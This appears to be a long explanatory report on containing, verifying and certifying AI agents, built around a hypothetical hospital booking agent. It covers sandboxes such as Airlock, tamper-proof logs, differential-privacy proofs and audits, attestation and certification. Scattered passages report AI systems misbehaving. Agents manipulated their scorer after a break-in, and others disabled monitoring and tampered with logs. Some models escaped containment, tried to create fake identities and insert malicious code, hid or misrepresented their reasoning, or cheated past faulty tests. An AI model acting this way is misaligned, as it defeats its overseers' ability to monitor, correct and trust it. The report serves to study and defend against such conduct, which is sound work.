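Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. Feng and colleagues separate it from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it works all day without supervision. Anthropic wants to increase autonomy while limiting what agents can reach. The 2025 paper argues against agents that run their own code beyond any predefined constraints, which Anthropic isn't proposing. A well-confined hospital agent could therefore be compatible with both positions.

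Researchers disagree about whether containment is already good enough. Anthropic calls mature tools a viable defence, whereas Mitchell said in 2025 that the technology wasn't robust enough. The answer depends on the worst that an agent could do within its limits. A booking agent that can only create appointments could at worst fill a calendar with false bookings, which staff can clear. But an agent that can read 10,000 records and send mail could make 10,000 people permanently lose their privacy. Anthropic's argument supports more autonomy for the booking agent, but the other agent would first need much narrower access.

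Researchers also differ on human supervision. Anthropic wants boundaries that make constant supervision unnecessary, while Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want to make supervision work. They point out that nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, and that reviewing only the final output misses many errors. A sandbox can't stop an agent from writing the wrong dose in a letter to the right patient, so even with a perfect sandbox, a hospital would need a person to check at least some of the agent's work.

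Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face and doubts that any boundary will hold for long. In Sabin (2026), *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. The agents in the July break-in kept coordinating even after they had found the answers to their test, and turned to manipulating the system that would score them.

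Cotra wants a new science of training models that don't try to cheat, along with minimum standards that apply to every company. Containment is still useful, because a hospital can install a better sandbox long before anyone develops that science. Anthropic combines limits on the environment with work on the model.

### The tools that researchers ask for

Other researchers have proposed more specific improvements, and the table lists the main ones. For example, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox, described in *Airlock*, whose rules should still hold if an agent takes over its own virtual machine.

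| Advance | Who asks for it | How it would work | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that survive a compromised agent | Abdollahi and colleagues | Hardware separates the agent from the software that checks it | Prototype tested on simulated hardware |
| Tamper-proof logs | Abdollahi and colleagues | An outside service keeps records that nobody can change | Working prototype, but large logs are hard to interpret |
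| Narrow, revocable keys | Anthropic | Each session gets limited access that staff can cancel | In use in some products, without a common standard |
| A benchmark for a whole privacy policy | Lahjouji and Colaco | One test follows data through every source and channel | Not yet built |
| Support for human supervisors | Mitchell and colleagues | Software and working practices help people stay attentive | Mostly proposals |
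| Minimum standards for training | Cotra, in Sabin | Companies train models not to cheat and follow the same rules | No agreed standard |

### Airlock

In most sandboxes, the program that enforces the rules depends on software that the agent might take over. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. They therefore assume that an attacker controls the agent from the start and has taken over the kernel of its virtual machine, and that the host's operating system may also be helping the attacker.

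Airlock uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory is hidden from the host by the processor and firmware (a small layer of built-in software). It runs the agent and its tools in one machine and puts the rules, passwords and logging in another, called the Airlock machine. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own and can reach a network or disk only through the Airlock machine, using a block of memory that no other software can read. The firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, and nobody can change this restriction while the system is running.

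Suppose the hospital agent wants to send Maria an appointment letter:

1. The hospital has listed the addresses and files the agent may use, and has stored the mail password in the Airlock machine. The agent has only a fake password.
2. The agent tries to connect to the mail service. A small program in its machine catches the attempt and passes it to the Airlock machine.
3. A supervisor program there checks the request against the hospital's list.
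4. The Airlock machine records the connection in an outside ledger and waits for a receipt.
5. It opens the connection, replaces the fake password with the real one and passes on the letter.

If the agent takes over its own machine's kernel, it can bypass the small program in step 2 and forge any request, but the supervisor still checks each request in step 3. A hostile host can delay or stop the work but can't read or change what passes between the two machines. If the agent found another route to the network, it still wouldn't have the real password.

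The trusted computing base includes the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, which has its own full Linux kernel. But the agent can't make system calls to that kernel and can only send requests to the software that handles files and network connections. The developers added about 12,600 lines of code across the system, and a flaw in the parts that process the agent's requests could let an attacker through.

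No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so the researchers measured speed on a small computer that emulated those features in software. They ran 12 tasks six times each and compared Airlock with a system that kept the agent and its supervisor in one confidential virtual machine. Airlock's average time per task was 91.4 seconds, 7% longer than the other system's 85.7 seconds. Work on the machine itself took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. Recording connections in the outside ledger raised Airlock's average to 95.0 seconds.

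Large transfers slowed much more, with data moving between the two machines at only 30% to 49% of normal speed. This would hardly affect a booking agent, but it could affect one that sends large files. The experiments tested whether Airlock worked and how fast it was, but not whether it could resist an attack. The researchers base their case for its security on an analysis of the design.

They also state what their guarantee leaves out:

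- physical attacks, and flaws in the processor or firmware;
- attacks that only stop the system from working;
- wrong answers from the agent;
- misuse of an approved outside service;
- some timing and other covert channels, which the design reduces but doesn't eliminate.

Stored files also need separate protection against someone secretly replacing them with older versions. For the hospital, misuse of approved services may be the most serious of the excluded threats. Abdollahi and colleagues present information-flow systems such as CaMeL and FIDES as a complement that can address it.

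### Tamper-proof logs

Airlock also protects the log of what an agent did. Each record includes a hash of the record before it, which is a short code computed from that record's text. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The Airlock machine sends groups of records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.

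An attacker who takes over the Airlock machine can write false records from then on but can't change those already sent. Records of file access and unencrypted web requests from the last few seconds might be lost. Records of new encrypted web connections are safe, because each connection waits until the ledger confirms its record. This wait averaged about a quarter of a second.

The log itself can be sensitive because it contains file names and the addresses the agent contacted. Nobody can delete an entry later, so a hospital would need to keep patients' names out of its file names.

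Complete logs are also hard to interpret. Sabin reports that in the July investigation, Cotra and two other researchers had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, plus 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They don't think it deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

Anthropic also warns that if an injected instruction makes an agent send out data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Lahjouji and Colaco rate auditing as a mature technique but stress that it detects violations rather than preventing them.

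### Keys for agents

To book Maria's appointment, the hospital agent needs a key that lets it create one calendar entry, not a receptionist's password. The hospital could make the key expire after the session and cancel it early if something went wrong. Claude Cowork's temporary keys already work this way. Cancelling a key stops further use but can't recover data the agent has already sent.

Companies have yet to agree on whose identity an agent should use. If the hospital agent uses the receptionist's identity, it gets all her permissions, and the calendar may not show which of them made a booking. If it has its own identity, the hospital can give it fewer permissions and trace its actions, but must also make sure that people can't use the agent to reach records they aren't allowed to see. Anthropic thinks the answer may be a mixture of the two and calls for common identity standards, since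 an agent may work with software from many companies.

### The missing benchmark

Existing benchmarks test privacy in one part of an agent at a time. Lahjouji and Colaco compared 13 groups of benchmarks, including tests of databases, document search, memory, tools and conversations between agents. None tested an agent across all its data sources under one stated privacy policy. An agent could therefore pass separate tests of its database and its memory, yet read a diagnosis from the database, save it in memory and later send it to another agent.

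Suppose the hospital allows only the patient and the treating team to learn a diagnosis. A full benchmark could require the agent to find Maria's record, book her next visit, save a note for later and send a request to the billing agent. Testers would check the database queries, the saved note, every message and the final answer for her diagnosis. They would also have to measure how much extra work the privacy rules caused for staff and whether the agent completed the task, since it could avoid leaks by doing nothing.

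Some existing tests cover parts of this. AgentDAM follows web agents through whole tasks, and AgentLeak examines the messages agents send each other. To build the full version, researchers first need a way to write one policy that covers the purpose, recipient and patient's consent for every step. They must also decide whether software should enforce that policy at each query, at each tool call or across the whole task. Lahjouji and Colaco consider these questions open.

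### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Supervisors must be able to notice anomalies, avoid relying on the system too much, and override it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do this at each decision. If they are right about approval fatigue, a hospital could appoint the supervisor the law requires and still have very little real oversight.

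Other official work deals with agents more directly, including a NIST project on their identity and authorisation, which bears on whose permissions an agent should use. The British government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

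### Doubts inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it, which makes them harder to monitor.

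Some sources think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping the most capable models for internal use, which would keep them away from hospitals and other customers. But the July and September escapes at OpenAI involved models that the company had not released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

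## How could a constraint be proved or tested?

Most of the tools researchers ask for would add limits to an agent, but a hospital also needs to know whether those limits work, and it can draw on three kinds of evidence. A proof shows that a mathematical model of a system has some property in every case. Testing means running the real system to look for a case where the property fails. Attestation is a report, signed by a machine's hardware, of which software the machine loaded.

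| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The property holds for every input, if the assumptions are true | Whether the real system matches the model | Noise of scale 10 gives the epilepsy count an ε of 0.1 |
| Test | The property fails, if the testers find a failure | Failures that nobody found | An attacker tries to guess from the answers who is in the data |
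| Attestation | Which program the machine loaded | Whether the program is correct, and what happens to it later | The server started the version of the query program that experts had reviewed |

Proof, attestation and testing work best together. A proof about a query program doesn't help the hospital if its server runs a different program, and attestation can rule that out. Tests can check the assumptions behind the proof. Researchers have made the most progress on this for differential privacy, because it has an exact definition.

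### How ordinary arithmetic broke the guarantee

The proof that Laplace noise gives differential privacy assumes real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers usually store them in floating-point form, which rounds them to about 16 digits. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that this difference can destroy the guarantee.

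He explains the idea with noise that is always an even number. Suppose a neighbour knows that the hospital's epilepsy count is 120 if Maria has epilepsy and 119 if she doesn't. However large the noise is, the neighbour can tell whether she has epilepsy, because the answer is even if she does and odd if she doesn't.

Floating-point noise has a less obvious pattern. To make Laplace noise, programs usually pick a random number between 0 and 1, take its logarithm and multiply by the noise scale. The random number comes from a limited set, such as the multiples of 2⁻⁵³, so some noise values come up too often and others never do. Floating-point numbers are also unevenly spaced. In an example from *Are We There Yet?* (2021), an interval starting at 10 contains about eight times as many as an interval of the same width starting at 100. As a result, adding noise to a count of 0 gives a different set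 of possible answers from adding it to a count of 1.

In one of Mironov's examples, the noise has a scale of 3 and the true count is either 0 or 1. The answer 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² can occur only if the count is 1, and the answer 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² only if it is 0. Anyone who sees either answer knows the true count for certain, which no value of ε allows. All four general-purpose systems then available to the public had this flaw, including Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT. The leak was in the noisy answer itself, so it was not stopped by the systems' defences against leaks through timing and shared state.

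Mironov's repair, the snapping mechanism, generates the noise more carefully and then rounds the noisy answer to a multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least the noise scale. The epilepsy count has a noise scale of 10, so the hospital would publish only multiples of 16, such as 112 or 128. Rounding moves an answer by at most 8, which is modest compared with the noise. If the hospital also limits answers to between −10,000 and 10,000, the extra privacy loss is about two trillionths by Mironov's theorem.

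*Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes new floating-point attacks that apply to existing libraries, and another repair.

### Proofs that a computer checks

de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, avoided floating-point numbers altogether. Their software, SampCert, uses whole numbers and exact fractions. They wrote it in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, in which a computer checks every step of each proof. SampCert draws its noise from the discrete Laplace distribution, a version of the Laplace distribution that contains only whole numbers.

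More than 12,000 lines of proof establish, among other things, that:

- the noise program produces each whole number with exactly the probability that this distribution gives it;
- adding this noise to a whole-number answer gives differential privacy, if the stated sensitivity is correct;
- further processing of an answer costs no privacy, and the losses from separate answers add up.

These theorems are about the steps the program carries out, so they close the gap that Mironov found. The developers also proved that two ways of generating the noise give identical results, so the program can switch to whichever is faster. For Gaussian noise, it ran more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation of the same method.

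Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's noise programs in its differential privacy products, but users still have to trust that engineers have translated the programs faithfully from Lean into a language called Dafny and then into Python. They also have to trust the processor and the operating system's source of random numbers. The developers haven't proved that the programs' running time reveals nothing. The proofs treat a dataset as a list and protect individual rows, so if a hospital's dataset had one row per visit, the verified program would protect visits instead of patients.

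SampCert also includes verified queries, but Amazon had not deployed them when the paper appeared. Amazon's existing queries are part of a highly optimised database and are much harder to replace than a noise generator.

*Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) instead presents a tool that checks programs written in an ordinary language, C++. The tool follows every path through a program, calculates the exact probability of each output and checks whether all the outputs satisfy the differential privacy inequality. In each of three versions of the ordinary Laplace program, it found an answer that was possible from one of two neighbouring counts and impossible from the other. This took 20 to 40 seconds with the faster of its two general methods. The tool also proved that the snapping mechanism kept its guarantee in every setting the researchers tried.

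Susag and Hsu ran these checks on 16-bit numbers, for which the usual random-number step has only 2,048 possible results. With the 64-bit numbers that most programs use, there are about nine quadrillion, far too many to check one by one. They believe their findings carry over to larger numbers, but they haven't proved it. SampCert's proofs avoid this problem because they cover all the cases at once, but people had to write them by hand.

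### Errors around the noise

Correct noise generation doesn't help if another part of the program supplies the wrong sensitivity. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. It attributes most violations to mistakes such as underestimating sensitivity, scaling the noise wrongly or miscounting the budget. Programming languages that rule out such errors have existed for years, but few companies use them because they would have to rewrite their software.

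Their method works more like a debugger. Suppose the hospital means to count at most 10 visits per patient, but a programmer forgot to apply the limit:

1. The tool runs the program on all the records and stores every noisy answer.
2. It removes one patient, runs the program again and feeds it the stored noisy answers in place of new ones.
3. It compares the two runs. Code that is supposed to see only noisy answers should behave identically, so any difference means that raw data has leaked into it.
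4. It also compares the true values that reached the noise step. If the patient was on dialysis and had 150 visits, the total falls by 150, although the program declared a sensitivity of 10.

This pair of runs proves, without any statistics, that the program is wrong, and it shows which part to fix. But the tool would have found nothing if the testers had removed a patient with five visits.

### What an attack can refute

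Testers who can't see inside a program can still attack it. In a membership test, an attacker looks at the output and guesses whether a particular person's record was in the data. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker guesses "in" when the record was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker guesses "in" when it wasn't.

The definition of differential privacy limits how far apart these rates can be. Let *D* be the data with Maria's record and *D′* the data without it, and let *S* be the set of all outputs that make the attacker say "in". Then TPR is Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] and FPR is Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]. The definition holds for every set of outputs, including this one, so

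TPR ≤ exp(ε) × FPR + δ

Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose a vendor claims that a model it fine-tuned on the hospital's letters has ε = 2, and a membership test achieves a true positive rate (TPR) of 30% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. With δ = 0, ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.01) = ln 30, or about 3.4. An ε of 2 would limit the TPR to at most exp(2) × 1%, or about 7.4%, at the same FPR.

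*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses a second inequality, which compares how often the attacker correctly and wrongly says "out". In this example it gives only ln(0.99/0.70), or about 0.35, so the auditor reports the larger figure from the first inequality.

The auditor measures both rates in a limited number of trials, so luck could explain part of the result. The auditor therefore replaces the TPR with the lowest value that fits the data and the FPR with the highest. The table shows this adjustment for the same measured rates, at 95% confidence overall.

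| Trials with Maria, and again without her | Lowest plausible TPR | Highest plausible FPR | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.2% | 5.4% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 29.1% | 1.2% | 3.2 |

With 100 trials of each kind the claim of ε = 2 survives, and with 1,000 it doesn't.

No number of trials can confirm a privacy claim, because a better attack might succeed where the ones tried have failed. Earlier audits of MST and AIM, two programs that generate synthetic data tables, had estimated a privacy loss of zero at a claimed ε of 1. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026) used a stronger test and measured a loss close to what the theory allows, which the earlier audits had been too weak to detect.

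### Auditing with one training run

Each trial in the example requires training a model from scratch, and fine-tuning a large model 2,000 times to check one number is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to get many trials from a single run. The auditor prepares canaries, invented records that are easy to recognise, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip the doubtful ones.

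If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance that any one guess is correct to exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1), which is about 88% for ε = 2. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 95 right. If ε were 2, the chance of getting at least 95 right would be at most 1.6%, so the auditor can reject the vendor's claim with more than 95% confidence. The difficult part was proving that guesses about many canaries in one model count almost as much as guesses about separate models.

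Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a model that classifies images. The mathematics guaranteed that ε was at most 4, and the audit showed that it was at least 1.8. The true value could have been anywhere between those bounds, so a bug that raised ε from 2 to 3 might have gone unnoticed.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this gap. Earlier audits lost information by turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess. During training with DP-SGD, a canary's score builds up over many noisy steps, so the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The new audit compares the curve for included canaries with the curve for excluded ones. When the theoretical ε was 8, the audit gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues. The auditor has to watch every training step, which a hospital could do only with the vendor's help,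 and the result depends on the scores following the assumed bell curve.

Some leaks escape any audit of one run that relies on guesses. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, give three programs with no differential privacy at all that such an audit would barely notice:

- **One person exposed.** The program publishes one random record. The auditor learns everything about one canary and nothing about the others.
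- **Rare disasters.** The program usually publishes nothing, but in 1% of runs it publishes the whole dataset. The auditor will probably see a harmless run.
- **Mixed signals.** Each person contributes a 0 or a 1, and the program publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Someone who knew every other value could work out Maria's, but the auditor doesn't know the other values.

Keinan and colleagues conclude that a one-run audit measures something weaker than differential privacy. It measures how well the average person is protected when the output is typical and the observer knows less than differential privacy assumes. They find that the mixing of signals is a large obstacle to auditing DP-SGD too, because each training step adds many people's contributions together.

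### Audits that report too much

An audit can also wrongly indicate that a correct program violates its privacy guarantee. The attack used in an audit gives each record a score, and the auditor chooses a threshold above which to guess that the record was in the dataset. Dorseuil, Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors tried several thresholds on the same data and reported the best result as if they had chosen its threshold in advance. The best result is partly luck, so the reported privacy loss is too high.

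In a reanalysis of earlier audits, the results exceeded the theoretical maximum up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Correct methods gave values 5% to 93% smaller. There was a similar problem in one-run audits, including the original, where the auditor chose the number of guesses that gave the best result.

One remedy is to choose the threshold on half of the trials and measure the attack on the other half. Another is to use a higher confidence level for each threshold. An auditor who tries 20 thresholds and wants 95% confidence overall can require 99.75% for each. In the example with 1,000 trials, this lowers the bound on ε from 2.7 to about 2.4, which still refutes the vendor's claim.

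Researchers are also extending audits to other parts of an agent. *SnapAudit* (2025) covers the examples in a model's prompt. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, audits artificial text, such as the letters a hospital might generate to test its software. The researchers train a second model on that text and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the original canaries than to similar text that was never in the original data. This test can detect a canary's influence even when no single artificial letter resembles it.

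### The seL4 proofs

Security engineering also has a well-known example of proof in seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that Klein and colleagues described in 2009. The kernel controls which program can use which memory and which programs can communicate, and leaves almost everything else to ordinary programs outside it. Its developers proved, with a computer checking each step, that about 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as a mathematical specification requires.

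Later proofs showed, as testing could not, that the specification enforces isolation. If the system's configuration gives the hospital agent no access to the payroll program's memory, the agent can't read or change that memory, whatever code it runs. For some processors, the proofs also cover the compiled program, so a faulty compiler can't undo the result.

seL4's proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes and that a small amount of start-up and low-level code is correct. Devices that write directly to memory need separate control. The isolation proofs don't cover timing, so two programs might still signal to each other by how long they take. If an administrator mistakenly gives the agent access to payroll, seL4 will allow it.

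Most agents also need Linux, because their tools run on it. A hospital could run Linux as a guest on top of seL4 and put the network proxy in a separate compartment. An agent that took over its Linux guest still couldn't alter the proxy's memory. But the proof wouldn't rule out flaws in the proxy itself, and the agent has to communicate with the proxy to send mail.

### Verified parts of today's sandboxes

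Proofs cover only parts of the sandboxes that companies use now. Researchers have proved that, under the WebAssembly specification, a valid program stays inside its own memory. The guarantee also depends on the compiler that turns the program into machine code, and researchers have verified only parts of that. Amazon's engineers have used a proof tool only on selected parts of Firecracker, the company's virtual machine monitor, and not on the Linux kernel it relies on.

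Policy languages are easier to verify because they do so little. Amazon's Cedar, for example, lets an organisation write rules such as "the booking agent may create appointments". Its engineers modelled the language in Lean and proved that it refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding something always overrides a rule permitting it. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. The engineers haven't proved that this program matches the model, but they test it by comparing its decisions with the model's on huge numbers of random requests.

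A hospital could benefit from similar checks on its own settings. Software can translate a set of access rules into logic and search for any request that breaks a stated limit, such as the booking agent asking to read a diagnosis. Checking network rules this way might catch the kind of configuration error that let an OpenAI model reach the internet in September, if the check examined the rules actually in force.

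Everything else relies on tests, whose results are easy to misread. Andronchik and Lokhmakov allowed an "inconclusive" verdict in their comparison of sandboxes, which they counted as neither a pass nor a fail. They also did not replay old attacks against each product, because surviving one attack is little evidence that a product would survive others of the same type. A vendor's claim that its sandbox blocks every known attack deserves caution for the same reason.

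### What attestation shows

Suppose experts have reviewed the hospital's query program and the vendor now runs it on a rented server. Attestation lets the hospital check, before it sends any records, that the server loaded the reviewed version:

1. The hospital sends the server a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. Trusted firmware on the server produces a report with that number and a hash of the software that the protected machine started with.
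3. The hardware's key signs the report.
4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the reviewed version. If they match, it releases the key to its data.

The attestation report identifies the program but doesn't show that it is correct. A server that loaded a program with Mironov's flaw would still pass attestation. The report also describes the software only as it was when measured, so an attacker who takes over the program an hour later may leave the hash unchanged. Abdollahi and colleagues, whose Airlock design relies on attestation, warn that it does not prove "that an agent is honest or that measured software remains uncompromised."

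This matters even more for a language model. A hash can confirm that the hospital is using the same model that passed last month's tests, so a vendor can't quietly substitute another. But a model that behaved well in those tests can still follow an injected instruction later.

Cryptography offers something similar without special hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a vendor can show, without revealing the records, that it ran a particular noise program correctly. Cebere and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't show whether the program's privacy claim is right.

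### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) want to extend proof from software components to the effects of an AI system on the world. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that testing can't give enough assurance for powerful systems, and proposes a design with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
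- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

For the hospital agent, the specification might be that no patient misses necessary treatment because of a booking. The world model would have to cover how urgent each patient's condition is, who reads their letters and what happens when someone arrives late. The verifier would have to show that the agent's bookings keep the risk of missed treatment below, say, one in a million.

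The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to write this down. "Necessary treatment" is a medical judgement on which doctors disagree. Nobody can list every way a booking might harm someone, and a proof doesn't cover the ways the model leaves out. A proof could also give false confidence. If the model assumes that patients read their letters within two days, a postal strike makes the one-in-a-million figure meaningless, even though every step of the proof is still correct. Mironov's discovery shows how easily this happens even in a much simpler case, where the only false assumption was about how computers store numbers.

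Supporters can reply that many useful limits can be stated without mentioning harm. "The agent's traffic reaches only these addresses" and "the booking tool cannot cancel appointments" refer only to things inside computers, which people have built and can describe exactly. seL4 and SampCert show that engineers can prove such properties. SampCert has the same three parts, with neighbouring datasets as its world model, the differential privacy inequality as its specification and Lean as its verifier.

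This reply is convincing, but it supports a smaller project than the one Dalrymple and colleagues describe. An agent could respect every such limit and still send Maria to the wrong clinic. The hospital can go a little further by adding rules that serve as proxies for patient safety, such as no two patients in one slot, no more than five changes a day to existing bookings and no urgent referral left without a date. Software can check each rule exactly, but whether the rules together keep patients safe is a medical question, which the hospital would have to answer by tracking patient outcomes.

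### Proofs written by AI

Little software has proofs, mainly because they take so much work to write. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. If effort grew only in proportion to code length, verifying Firecracker's 85,000 lines would take almost 200 person-years, and changes to the code would require further work on the proof.

Language models could make proving software correct much less work. In *VeruSAGE* (2025), Yang, Neamtu and colleagues tested them on 849 proof tasks from eight pieces of systems software written in Rust. The best combination of model and agent completed more than 80% of the tasks. Those models are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

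Writing proofs is also an unusually safe task to give to an AI that nobody fully trusts. A separate, much smaller program checks each step and rejects an invalid proof of a fixed statement, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. A hospital's supplier could in principle use a powerful model to write proofs about the sandbox that will confine that model.

The checker doesn't test whether the statement was worth proving. In the *VeruSAGE* tasks, people specified what each piece of software should do, and the models only had to write the proofs. A model that also writes the specification might leave out a difficult case or add an assumption that makes the proof trivial. This is a realistic worry, since Vaid's agents often cheated to get past a faulty test. People therefore need to read the specification and the list of assumptions, which should be much shorter than the proof. The checker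 should reject any assumption they haven't approved.

With that precaution, making proofs easier to produce could make a large difference to the small programs that a sandbox depends on. The network proxy, the privacy budget tracker and the label checker are all short enough to verify, and people can state the rules they must follow. Developers could also have a model repair the proofs whenever they update the code, which would make it easier to install security fixes quickly.

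Larger systems will take longer, partly because they require work beyond the proofs. Amazon had verified queries from SampCert but found them hard to fit into its database. Making proofs easier to produce also won't correct a flaw in a processor or a mistake in the list of approved addresses.

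## Who could certify an agent's constraints, and on what evidence?

Even if the hospital had a proof for its query program and good test results for its sandbox, few patients could judge that evidence themselves. They would have to trust a certificate, which is a named body's statement that a system meets a specified standard, based on specified evidence. Certification adds four things to verification. A published standard fixes the criteria in advance, so a vendor can't choose them after seeing the results. An independent assessor checks the evidence, since the vendor profits from a pass. A defined scope identifies the exact system and its conditions of use, and an expiry date means someone must check the system again.

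Anyone with a copy of Lean can recheck SampCert's proofs, whether or not they have been certified. Certification doesn't guarantee that a product has been properly verified, since a careless assessor can certify it on very little evidence.

### A certificate for the hospital agent

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, usually enclosing whatever the designer controls. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks. If it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks that no designer could control. For the hospital agent, the boundary should enclose the model, the sandbox, the network proxy, the label checker and the query service. The mail provider's servers stay outside, so the certificate can only list their security as an assumption.

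The table contains drafts of the other entries, with invented figures. The drafts are for the case where the hospital has made the private query service the only way to get statistics and has restricted what the calendar tool can do.

| Entry | What the certificate would state |
|---|---|
| System | The model's version and hash, and the versions of the agent software, sandbox, proxy, label checker and query service |
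| Tools | Noisy counts, one patient's booking details at a time, a calendar that can create appointments but not cancel them, mail, and a microVM for running code |
| Egress rules | Only the hospital's calendar and its own account at the mail provider |
| Adversary | Anyone who can write text that the agent reads, and the model itself, but not administrators or people with physical access |
| Unit of privacy | All the records of one patient |
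| Privacy loss | ε ≤ 0.5 and δ = 0 per quarter, ε ≤ 2 and δ = 0 per year, and the running total since the first release |
| Evidence | A proof for the noise program, an audit of the query service, attestation at each start, and the results of attacks on the sandbox |
| Not covered | Wrong bookings, errors in letters, facts about whole groups, and timing channels |
| Expiry | One year after issue |
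| Changes that void it | A new tool, a wider permission, a new address, another route to the records, or a serious published flaw that the hospital leaves unfixed for 14 days |

The δ is zero because the query service uses only Laplace noise and adds up the privacy losses by basic composition. An ε of 0.5 per quarter allows five questions as accurate as the epilepsy count, or 25 with five times the error. Managers may find this too few, but the certificate at least requires them to decide in advance how much privacy to give up.

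Renewing the certificate doesn't reset the privacy loss. After five years at the limit of ε = 2 a year, the total for a patient who was in the data throughout can reach ε = 10. The draft includes a running total because a patient who read only the latest year's figure would see ε = 2.

The sandbox entry has no equivalent of ε, so the assessor has to describe how hard somebody tried to break the sandbox. OpenAI's October tests might have found no way out of a microVM if they had used a weaker model and a thousandth of the tokens. The assessor should therefore record which models attacked the sandbox, their computing budget and the date.

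### What existing schemes examine

Governments have certified security products under the Common Criteria, an international standard, since the 1990s. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the product's version, the threats it should resist, the assumptions and the security functions. A licensed laboratory then examines the design, repeats some of the vendor's tests and tries to break the product. A national body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. The best-known levels run from 1 to 7 and measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a product with very modest security claims can still receive a high level.

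This approach would suit the hospital's network proxy or virtual machine monitor, because engineers can specify exactly what each should do. It would not suit the language model, which has no such specification for a laboratory to test against.

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226) is the nearest thing to a standard for the statistics. It works as a checklist for a vendor's claim, with the questions arranged in a pyramid. Near the top are ε and the unit of privacy. Below them are the correctness of the algorithm and software, and then data security and how the organisation collects the data. A failure lower down can make a small ε meaningless, for example if an agent finds an old database password. The guidelines also describe common mistakes, called privacy hazards. But NIST doesn't assess products against the guidelines or issue certificates, so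 the hospital would have to find its own expert.

At least one scheme certifies agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for agents, publishes the AIUC-1 standard, which covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to the audit firm Schellman, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with further testing every quarter. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the tests look for prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and data leakage, among other things. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman carries out the audit.

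Both firms sell these audits. So does BSI, the British standards body, whose *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promotes the certificate as credible, independent evidence. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in an online catalogue of quality standards, cautions that the scheme is a commercial initiative of a single small company. The scheme nevertheless gained some standing in June, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, announced that companies on its public security register could display an AIUC-1 mark beside their entry. The mark records that a company holds the certificate and involves no further test.

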